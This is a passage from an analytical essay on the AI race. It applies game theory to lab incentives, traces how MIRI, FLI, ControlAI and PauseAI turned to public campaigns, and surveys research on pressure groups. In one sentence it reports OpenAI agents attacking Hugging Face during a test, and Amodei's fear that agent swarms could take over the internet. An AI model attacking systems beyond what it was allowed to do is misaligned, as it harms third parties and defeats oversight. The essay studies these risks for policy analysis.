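| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the assurance game, a lab that expects its rival to stop does better by stopping too, which is worth 4, than by racing, which is worth 3. If it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing. Stopping together and racing together are therefore both stable, and which one the labs reach depends on how much they trust each other. If a lab thinks its rival will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Stopping is better once *p* is above two-thirds, so mutual assurance is enough to make both labs stop without any threat of punishment.

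In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 5, so a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, even if it is certain the rival will stop. Both labs therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by stopping together. They need enforcement to reach that outcome. If fines or lost chips reduce the value of racing by more than 1, racing alone is worth less than 4 and the labs are back in an assurance game. If the penalty is more than 2, stopping is best whatever the rival does.

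Descriptions of the AI race often fit both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, because stopping alone is the worst outcome for a lab in either one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), for example, called the race a prisoner's dilemma because a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would want to continue even if it knew that everyone else had stopped. Anthropic thinks many labs would. According to Quartz (2026), it warned in June 2026 that the incentive "to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carried on during a pause could inherit the lead.

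Others think that governments, at least, are in an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence is so dangerous even to the winner that each state would rather cooperate than race if the other does too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank the outcomes the same way, but only after raising the value they assign to cooperation from 3 to 5, partly because it may make war less likely. A somewhat different guess at that value could have produced a prisoner's dilemma instead.

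FLI's Aguirre and his colleague Risto Uuk helped to write a more detailed model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when the cost of losing control, *C*, satisfies

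*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85. *P* is the state's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. *B* measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. It equals (1 − *s*) divided by a measure of how uncertain the technology is.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with that uncertainty set at 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, racing is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

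Most people would surely put human extinction above 8.9, so under the model, racing looks like a misjudgment of the stakes or the odds. But governments act on the harms they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates. They think perceptions are changing, and cite polls, expert statements and the AI summits of 2023 and 2024. In September 2026, though, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A government that believes this rates the winner's advantage very highly, and will keep racing unless it fears a loss of control even more.

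The halt groups do not all assume the same game:

- **MIRI** believes a lab that races alone dies with everyone else, which removes the temptation to race altogether. Anyone who agreed would stop without being forced. Yudkowsky nevertheless wants AI chips under international supervision, and would have the great powers destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He seems to think the US and China could reach an assurance game once they understood the danger, while others would need enforcement.
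- **PauseAI** assumes both games. Its "trapped" companies and states would stop if they could count on the others, and its "reckless" ones would not.
- **FLI** also uses both. The executives who told Tegmark they wanted a pause but felt trapped were describing an assurance game, while Aguirre's proposal to make executives personally liable is a penalty of the kind a prisoner's dilemma requires.
- **ControlAI** is harder to place. Its licences and prohibitions suggest that companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. But it expects individual countries to pass bans before there is a treaty, which would be irrational for a country that was in one.

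A group that is unsure which game it faces can still reasonably ask for enforcement. Any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the assurance game, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Enforcement would require inspections and penalties that may turn out to have been unnecessary, and Yudkowsky's version would also carry a small risk of war.

### Why five fairly cautious labs may still race

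More competitors make a voluntary stop harder. Suppose, as an illustration, that five labs could build superintelligence and each had an 80 per cent chance of stopping, independently of the others. The chance that all five would stop is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). If insiders made one lab certain to stop, the chance of all five stopping would rise only to 41 per cent. For all five to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping, each lab would need about a 98 per cent chance.

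The result is worse if each lab considers what the others will do. In the assurance game, a lab should stop only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will stop too. With five labs, it must be that sure that all four others will stop. If each of them is independently 80 per cent likely to stop, the chance that all four will is only 41 per cent. So the lab races, and so do the others, even though they would all prefer that everyone stop.

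The weakest assumption here is that the labs decide independently. Lab leaders watch each other closely, and the nine hours Berkowitz described suggest that one public commitment can bring several more. If the five decisions were perfectly linked, there would be an 80 per cent chance that all the labs stopped. An inside strategy could therefore still help if it worked on several labs at once, but a law binding all five would link their decisions more reliably.

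### When a careful leader could be enough

The best argument for an inside strategy is that it could help a careful lab finish its safety work before a rival overtakes it. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab is 18 months ahead of its nearest rival and needs 12 months of safety work before it can build superintelligence safely. It can stop, do the work and still finish first. If its lead is only six months, its rival overtakes it halfway through. Someone who joined the lab with the six-month lead and helped to cut the safety work from 12 months to five might do more good than any treaty campaigner.

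Anthropic has long acted on a version of this view. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and makes its rivals compete on safety. Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Karnofsky and Kaplan also still think it matters that careful people build the most advanced systems.

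But Amodei, the best-known defender of the careful-lab strategy, now says that his own lab, Anthropic, cannot gain the necessary time by itself. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. Anthropic has therefore committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but Amodei wants the industry and then governments to coordinate the slowdown.

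Amodei applies the same arithmetic to countries, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US research lead at a few months, much less than the year or two Amodei would like. Parrack still thinks the US has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The US lab could use up its lead working on safety and then keep up using only part of its computing power.

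That calculation helps the US more than it helps any one lab, because a lab's closest competitors may be other American companies with similar resources. Parrack also warns that the US could lose its lead overnight if China stole the models, and that the labs are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state.

A lead also does little to restrain the lab or country behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, suppose one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, with everything else as before. That state would pause even against a racing rival once losing control was about as bad as a safe win is good. The state behind would keep racing until losing control was about 3.7 times as bad, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up.

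A general slowdown may also suit whichever lab is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

How long the safety work will take is even less certain than how long the lead will last. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios reported both statements. If nobody knows whether the work will take one year or 20, a lab can't be sure that a 12-month lead is enough.

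Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks this uncertainty also counts against Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Much of the safety work would then happen during development, and a careful lab might need only a short lead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. Relying on such tests, they say, is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus objects that they never show why there should be such a sharp break. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly complains that their book assumes, without really arguing for it, that there is no point in waiting for more warning signs.

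Even if a careful lab won the race, it would still have to stop every other developer. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one side builds superintelligence, but they admit that the loser might carry on and build its own. The winner could either use its system to impose its will or get governments to pass a ban. Imposing its will would give a private company the sort of power that ControlAI and FLI most object to, and a ban is what the halt groups already want. In 2017, MIRI took the idea of a careful project seriously enough to write down what an adequate one would need.

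### Promises to stop if others stop

A lab that will not stop alone can still promise to stop if its rivals do. OpenAI made a related promise in its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This would end the race by having everyone help the leader. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project was good enough and close enough to success, and a company with billions at stake could easily decide that it was not.

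In 2026 labs and their staff came closer to offering a joint stop. In June Anthropic, which had dropped its own pause commitment earlier in the year, said a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. In July about 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They were not yet asking for a pause, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they wanted the option of one later.

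Even if five labs each sincerely promise to stop once the other four have stopped, all five can race forever without breaking their word. Somebody has to set a date or a trigger that applies to all of them at once. In September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the labs to do roughly that in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, by immediately negotiating a common framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their calls were a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt.

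Labs that try to agree among themselves may also break the law. US antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that it might prevent a coordinated pause. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of accepting outside evaluators, which OpenAI also promised to do, but less clearly true of a joint limit on development. Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support.

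The promises also leave open who the "others" are. If they include Chinese developers, as Bessent's remarks imply, then American labs cannot meet the condition by themselves, however sincere they are. Governments would have to agree on when to stop, how to verify that everyone had, and what to do about anyone who continued, and those agreements would amount to most of a treaty.

### Which explanations the argument makes unnecessary

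Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on distrust of a lab's motives or lack of access to it. Someone who trusted Anthropic's leaders completely could still accept the argument, and a halt group that gained full control of one lab would still have to worry about all the others. The groups could therefore have chosen public movements and treaties even without distrust and exclusion, though both may have influenced their choice.

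If a lab could make superintelligence safe and had a long enough lead, the race argument alone would not rule out relying on it. The groups therefore have to believe either that no lab could do the safety work or that no lab's lead is long enough. The second claim is easier to defend because people who disagree about how hard alignment is can still accept it. The argument also assumes that other developers would continue if one stopped, that slowing the race slightly would do little good, and that governments have a reasonable chance of agreeing on a binding rule.

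The argument also explains the demand for a treaty better than it explains the appeal to the public. *Pacing the Frontier*, a direct appeal by employees to the US government, started from much the same view of competition. A group that chooses marches and mass campaigns must also believe, as PauseAI does, that governments will not act without pressure from voters.

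## How much access each group had before it chose the public route

Under the race argument, a group would turn to governments even if every lab had welcomed it. MIRI and FLI had long known many of the people who founded and ran the labs when they called for a halt. ControlAI grew out of a smaller AI company, and only PauseAI began among people with no ties to the labs. This history counts against the explanation that a lack of access pushed the groups towards the public. If it had, their campaigns should have followed refusals, and the best-connected groups should have started last.

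### MIRI: two decades of trying to help the builders

MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, began with an inside strategy. There were no frontier labs in 2001, but a few companies and academics hoped to build human-level AI, and Yudkowsky wanted them to do it safely. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a book-length design for an AI that would stay benevolent as it became smarter than people. In it, Yudkowsky considered three policies: governments could regulate AI, humanity could give it up, or supporters could back the projects most likely to get it right. He rejected the first two.

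He thought the main factor favoring safety was that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to solve the problem. He expected legislators, or a committee of eminent scientists, to impose whatever rules sounded most plausible to them, such as laws of obedience that no AI could override, and he thought those rules would not work. He also could not imagine a law that would guarantee a safe design and that a court could check. An inspector can see whether a program has a certain feature, but not whether its programmers understood what the feature was for.

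Yudkowsky thought that giving up AI, then called relinquishment, was practically impossible. Even if the US and most other countries banned it, computing power would keep getting cheaper, putting AI within reach of a country that ignored the ban, then a faction, and finally a lone hacker. The ban would also hide the work and give the lead to people who cared less about safety. He suggested that anyone who thought humanity could renounce AI should test this by first getting humanity to renounce nuclear weapons. He also expected public campaigns to spread fear of the wrong things. A group that kept to realistic dangers would do less harm, but he thought it "spectacularly unlikely that such an advocacy group will exist".

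So the institute set out to develop its own safe AI and persuade other projects to copy its methods. It chose this inside strategy because it doubted governments and the public, and it did so long before any frontier lab existed that could give or deny it access.

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the institute had made a fundamental error. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that the most powerful systems would run on $5 billion computers and belong to the corporations and governments that paid for them, not to researchers. Corporations would give these systems the goal of making profit, and governments the goal of gaining political or military power. The same organisations would end up with any well-meaning researcher's breakthrough, because they could read about it, buy it or seize it. Hibbard wrote that "only a strong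 public movement driving government regulation" could make them protect everyone else's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development, and compared his proposed rules to those for cars and household chemicals.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world, and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that anyone able to build a safe AI could also make it fair to everyone, so there was nothing to fight over, and that people who tried to build one for profit or power would not understand it well enough to control it. He saw no chance of enforcing safe design on a developer who opposed it, since he could not write guidelines that would protect a researcher who did not already understand the problem deeply. Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds of a good outcome,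 and said that no advocate of regulation had ever done so. Hibbard (2003) answered that his argument rested on how dangerous AI would probably be without regulation, and that he did not claim to know exactly how to regulate it.

Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that a conference on the future of AI had no speaker in favour of regulation. He wanted a public movement like the environmental one, and treaties on intelligent weapons like those on nuclear weapons. The same day, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), he asked how anyone would enforce a safe design without government, unless the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world. But even Hibbard did not want a halt. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he said it would be impossible to slow AI down because investors, politicians,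 armies and doctors all had strong reasons to want it. He still hoped for a political movement, but one that would make AI benefit everyone.

Hibbard recommended the public route 20 years before MIRI took it, mainly because he distrusted powerful organisations. MIRI later adopted much of his method, but not his reason. Yudkowsky still sees the danger as an accident that would kill the people who caused it, but he has changed his mind about what the law can do. A halt avoids part of his old objection, because inspectors have to find large collections of chips, not judge whether a design is safe. The lone hacker is also less of a worry for now, since training a frontier model takes vast numbers of chips that very few companies can make.

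### A conversation with a future lab head

By 2013 MIRI had little interest in improving other people's AI projects. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of a meeting Karnofsky called because he and his friends kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. The friends included Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic years later, and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, came to defend the strategy.

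Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope that MIRI could give research results to an AI project that was about to destroy the world and thereby make its system safe. Another group's project could succeed, but its staff would need to be far more concerned about safety from the start than he saw in any existing project, because he doubted that anyone could add safety to a finished system whose design had ignored it. MIRI was therefore gathering people to do research rather than to influence others.

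Steinhardt thought there was more of a sliding scale. The more technical safety research people did in advance, the later a developer could add the results. Building safety in from the start would need the least research but much more outreach to developers. Amodei doubted that a component such as a vision system would make an AI dangerous just because nobody could see exactly how it worked.

Steinhardt and Amodei's view implied that it made sense to join an ordinary AI project and make it safer, and Amodei went on to work at Google and then OpenAI. On Yudkowsky's view, such a job would do little good unless the people in charge already agreed with him. MIRI's leaders had access that most campaigners never get, because they could argue about this face to face with Amodei, who would later run a frontier lab. That access did not settle their disagreement with him about engineering.

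### Six requirements for a project worth joining

Four years later, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky answered an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. He listed what a project would need before he could recommend it, and graded each requirement from "token", the lowest level worth mentioning, through "improving" to "adequate", with higher levels for some. The table gives the token and adequate levels.

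| Requirement | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who opposes alignment work controls the project | Everyone in command, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff may keep some ideas secret | All staff agree to secrecy, and each person learns only what they need to know |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | A major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
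| Commitment to the common good | Leaders do not openly favour dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders commit to preserving human values in the long run, and to not harming humanity in the meantime |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders realise that an AI will not automatically do what they want | The technical lead can invent deep new alignment methods and has almost unlimited authority to use them |
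| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

Yudkowsky put so much weight on secrecy and security because he expected the leading project to spend at least a year with a system it could not yet safely use to stop other projects. During that time, he thought, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. He also thought it mattered who controlled the first such AI, even if alignment worked. Those people would have to watch every other project and could veto any use of AI they disliked, so bad leaders could ruin the future without killing anyone.

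He thought alignment mindset was the hardest requirement to meet, because people who are only ordinarily cautious cannot recognise deeper caution in others and so cannot tell whom to hire. A new project would therefore lack it by default, however much its funders cared. He wrote that getting it at the time essentially meant trusting him or Soares, or possibly Paul Christiano.

He concluded that there were "literally zero projects they can join", and that none came close. But he guessed that it might be possible to save the Earth if DeepMind set up a closed group with good security, trustworthy command and a real alignment mindset. He thought OpenAI was further behind in several ways but did significantly better safety research. To get a serious contender out of OpenAI, he would have started by founding a separate organisation with the researchers who could pass a screening.

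*Six Dimensions* is some of the best evidence that doubt about adequacy shaped MIRI's choice. Yudkowsky wrote it five years before MIRI turned to policy, so he was not defending a public campaign. Four of the six requirements concern competence or resources, and a well-intentioned lab could fail all four. The other two involve the character of the people in charge, but he accused his examples of unsuitable commanders, Larry Page and Elon Musk, more of bad judgement than of bad faith. By his account, Page expected AI to be friendly automatically, and Musk had apparently wanted to publish superhuman AI for anyone to use.

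Yudkowsky was no more optimistic about governments. He said a single worldwide project with far more money and computing power than anyone else was unrealistic, and warned people not to attempt it because they would only create a more dangerous competitor. His later support for a treaty is therefore hard to read as a preference for governments over companies as builders of superintelligence, since he now wants governments to stop everyone from building it.

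Yudkowsky's standard is weak because outsiders cannot check it. If only two or three people in the world could supply the alignment mindset, and one of them was judging the labs, a lab could hardly pass without putting one of them in charge. Anthropic began in 2021 as a separate organisation of former OpenAI researchers, which sounds a little like what he had suggested, but he makes no exception for it. A sceptic could fairly ask what evidence would have persuaded him that a lab was adequate.

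### From failed research to policy

In public, MIRI was still trying to help the labs. At the end of 2017, it told donors that no adequate project existed but that it could see various ways for one to emerge (MIRI, 2017). Such a project would need a large enough lead to spend time on safety. It would then build an AI with only the abilities needed to end the immediate danger, giving humanity time to think about its future. MIRI would find approaches that were easier to align and share them with the leading developers, with whom it was "generally on good terms".

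MIRI had good reason to think so. One of its research associates, Ramana Kumar, worked at DeepMind. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) mentions a paper that another associate, Stuart Armstrong, had written with three DeepMind researchers, including the lab's co-founder Shane Legg. It also summarises that year's work by Evan Hubinger, who was then a MIRI researcher and is now at Anthropic.

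The research that Soares declared a failure in 2020 tried to find new foundations for AI that people could align. It avoided gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that labs use to train their models. Soares could not tell whether it failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. MIRI then considered housing a wider range of research, committing to an entirely new approach, or carrying the old ideas forward in another form. All three options were research rather than policy. MIRI was not short of money. Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million that year, and it chose not to hold a winter fundraiser.

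MIRI wrote that until recently it had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. It turned to policy in 2023, when the public and politicians proved more receptive than it had expected, so the failure of its research was not the only reason it turned to the public.

Lisa Thiergart's dissent suggests that people at MIRI could still imagine working with the labs at that point. She agreed that a short campaign for regulation could help, but she wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and produce technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She would have taken technical arguments to government science advisers, regulators and lab decision-makers instead of philosophical arguments to the public. MIRI's leaders published her objection in a footnote and did not argue there that the labs would refuse to listen, but Thiergart also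 gave no example of MIRI having changed a lab's plans.

MIRI's history therefore gives little support to the idea that exclusion drove it to the public, and considerable support to the idea that doubts about adequacy did. It is less useful for judging leverage, because MIRI mostly used its contacts to discuss research and offer better methods. It never ran a serious campaign to persuade a lab to stop, so its experience doesn't show whether one would have worked.

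### FLI: private meetings, investments and then a letter

FLI used its access much more. Its five founders in 2014 included Tegmark, Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn and Victoria Krakovna, who later became an alignment researcher at DeepMind. In January 2015 FLI brought AI researchers and company leaders, including DeepMind's founders and Elon Musk, to a private conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter from the meeting called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and Musk gave FLI $10 million to fund some of that research.

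In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles for AI. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one state or organisation. This was close to the best access FLI could have had, but the principles carried no penalties, and the signatories went on to compete.

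Tallinn tried to gain influence by investing. He made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype, and in 2009 a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant helped convince him that AI was a threat. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety and to "displace money that doesn't care". He joined DeepMind's board, but his fund ended up owning only about 1 per cent of the company.

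MIRI introduced Tallinn, a founder of FLI, to Amodei, and Tallinn later led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. When he invested, he liked the idea of a safety-focused lab but worried that another competitor would speed up the race. He did not want a board seat and argued for giving one to Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had by then moved to Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser served on the board until 2024.

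In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". FLI had just published its letter asking for a six-month pause, and Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company's policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic much more safety conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he was no longer sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power companies could use to train new models. A cap could have reduced the value of his investments, so his change of mind is stronger evidence than the same opinion from someone with no money at stake.

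Three years later Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu on a podcast that he had fairly good relationships with the leaders of the top AI companies, though he had not spoken to Altman for about two years. When Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of its powerful Mythos model, Tallinn said he had played no direct part. He said that each stakeholder had less and less of a voice as Anthropic and its board grew, and that events moved so fast he could hardly follow them from outside the Bay Area.

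Tallinn blamed this on the race between labs rather than on bad character. He told Hsu that many lab leaders believe in the danger, although admitting it also helps them recruit. Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead to work on safety. Tallinn said that plan stopped working when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint in 2017, and blamed Musk. Tallinn is in an awkward position because he helped fund one of the competitors.

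People who worried about safety have repeatedly founded new labs. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that two of DeepMind's founders met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman then discussed OpenAI as a more responsible rival to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. These founders had far more than access because they could decide how to run their own labs, but they could not decide whether other labs would race, and each new lab added a competitor.

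FLI's leaders now say they never expected the labs to pause in 2023. Tallinn told Hsu that FLI chose a six-month limit after an internal debate, partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen without government intervention. This agrees with what Tegmark said six months after the letter was published, but both men were speaking after the letter had failed. Tallinn's disappointment in April 2023 suggests he had hoped for at least a few signatures from the labs. But the letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause, so FLI had a fallback from the start.

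After FLI ran out of leverage over the labs, it turned to legislators before it turned to the public. Tallinn said that for a while its strategy was to talk to legislators and shape regulation, but that this had not gone far with the Trump administration. By April 2026 he was therefore moving towards creating popular demand for rules, which would make it easier for politicians to act.

Of the four histories, FLI's best supports the claim that groups went public because they lacked leverage. FLI tried private meetings, voluntary principles and, through Tallinn, ownership before it publicly asked for a pause. Its history does not prove that working from the inside achieves nothing. Tallinn credited Anthropic with holding back its first chatbot over safety concerns, and he called the delay of Mythos the first serious sign that a company might restrain itself. But even Tallinn, one of Anthropic's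 first backers, could not claim to have caused the Mythos delay.

### ControlAI: campaigners from a small AI company

ControlAI's founders came from the AI industry, though not from a frontier lab. They had worked at Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to do alignment research and sell AI products to pay for it. Andrea Miotti led Conjecture's policy work before he founded ControlAI in 2023, and one of Conjecture's founders later devised the Direct Institutional Plan. They knew how companies build and finance AI, but Conjecture was far too small to give them any say over what OpenAI or DeepMind did.

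ControlAI started with short campaigns, partly because it needed to establish its funding. One dealt with the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, another with the European Union's AI Act, and a third with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people). These campaigns mentioned extinction but also covered many other topics. ControlAI then raised money for a longer campaign on superintelligence and tried conventional policy work, but could not tell whether its efforts were making any difference. After that, it began the Direct Institutional Plan.

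Policy experts warned ControlAI's staff that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding rules, and some recommended raising current issues instead. ControlAI decided to test this by asking the politicians. Its founders had worked alongside many of the people in AI safety who kept quiet and had received their advice, which helps to explain why its plan is so critical of them.

This history gives some support to the organisational fit explanation, because the need for money influenced which subjects ControlAI took up first. But ControlAI tried to change what governments did from its first campaign, when it had little money, and kept doing so when it had more. It had not tried and failed to persuade the labs before turning to governments, so its history shows very little about whether private persuasion could have worked. At most, it shows that people who knew the industry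 well did not think private persuasion was worth trying first.

### PauseAI: volunteers without lab ties

Joep Meindertsma was running a small Dutch software company when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. He stepped back from the company to campaign, and in May he and a handful of others protested outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. Holly Elmore, who started the separate American group, was an evolutionary biologist who had been researching wild animal welfare. Neither had worked at a frontier lab, and most of the volunteers who joined them had no more influence over one than any other member of the public.

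Lack of access therefore better explains PauseAI's choice than the other groups' choices. A few volunteers with placards could get a journalist's attention much more easily than a meeting with Altman. But PauseAI had never had any access, so its protests were not a response to losing it. Its founders could also see how little access had done for others. Two months before PauseAI's first protest, FLI had asked the labs to pause, and they had carried on. After that, PauseAI might well have chosen to protest even if OpenAI had invited it to a meeting.

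The dates also make it unlikely that exclusion drove all four groups. FLI published its letter in March 2023, and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* appeared a week later. PauseAI started in May, and ControlAI was campaigning by the autumn. All four went public within a few months of each other despite their different levels of access, and FLI, which perhaps had the best contacts, went first. Their access to the labs did not suddenly change that spring, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI a subject that voters and politicians wanted to discuss, so a public campaign had a chance of being heard.

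## Whether lab access predicts what an organisation asks for

Four halt groups are too few to show whether access generally changes how an organisation campaigns. Political scientists have studied the same question among hundreds of ordinary pressure groups, but they measured access to governments, not companies. The traditional view in Europe was that groups with good contacts lobby quietly, while groups that officials ignore go to the press or protest in the streets because they have no alternative.

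### Why ordinary pressure groups go public

Binderkrantz (2005) tested this view in *Interest Group Strategies* by surveying all national interest groups in Denmark. Most groups lobbied officials and politicians directly and also ran media campaigns or mobilised their members. Groups that did more direct lobbying also tended to do more campaigning and mobilising. Groups with a privileged position lobbied decision-makers more, but groups without one did not make up for it with public campaigns. The groups that used public pressure most were cause groups, which campaign for a broad aim rather than their members' own interests, and groups that had to compete for members.

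In 2008, Binderkrantz and Krøyer surveyed Danish groups about one issue that each had recently worked on (*Customizing strategy*, 2012). About 45 per cent of the groups replied, and the analysis covered 577 politically active groups. Each group described its goal and rated how often it had used various tactics and how much they mattered. To measure access, Binderkrantz and Krøyer asked whether civil servants had contacted the group about the issue, sent it draft laws for comment or given it a seat on a committee.

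The table shows how strongly some characteristics of a group or its goal were associated with three strategies, after adjusting for the other characteristics. An effect of 0.5 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the characteristic was associated with an increase of half a standard deviation in the strategy. An asterisk marks effects that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Characteristic | Lobbying civil servants | Media work | Protest |
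|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access to officials | 0.52* | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| Being a public interest group | −0.11* | 0.18* | 0.23* |
| Goal serves society in general | −0.02 | 0.19* | 0.09* |
| Goal would bring major change | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Goal leaves room for compromise | 0.08* | 0.19* | 0.10* |
| Goal is technical | 0.11* | −0.06 | −0.09* |

Organisations with more access lobbied civil servants much more, though the two measures overlap because receiving draft laws for comment counted as access and replying to requests for comment counted as lobbying. Access made no clear difference to media work or protest.

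The size of the change a group wanted made no clear difference either, so the radical nature of a halt does not explain why its supporters go public. It matters more that they are public interest groups with a very broad goal, protecting everyone from extinction, and that "pause AI" is an easy slogan. But groups whose goals left room for compromise were more active in every way, and a ban on superintelligence leaves little room for it. All the characteristics Binderkrantz and Krøyer measured, including staff size, explained only about 17 per cent of the variation in media work and 15 per cent in protest. Leaders' own beliefs could easily account for some of the rest.

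The pattern also appears outside Denmark. Dür and Mateo (2013), in *Gaining access or going public?*, surveyed national associations in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Latvia and Spain. They found that the type of group strongly influenced whether it sought access or went public. The differences between citizen groups, business associations and professional associations were largest among groups with plenty of resources. This suggests that citizen groups do not go public just because they are poor. PauseAI's spending plans also suggest this, since they include no work with the labs at any budget.

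Comparisons of whole political systems give the access explanation some support. Binderkrantz and Krøyer cite research showing that groups in Spain, France and Italy, where political systems are relatively closed, valued public campaigning more than groups in more open countries such as Germany and the United Kingdom. Beyers (2004) also found that institutions affected whether and how European associations combined public campaigns with inside lobbying. By this standard, a frontier lab is a very closed system. It has no duty to consult anyone about its next model, and even a campaigner its chief executive likes has no vote. If all outsiders have so little say, differences in how well they know the executives might not change their tactics much.

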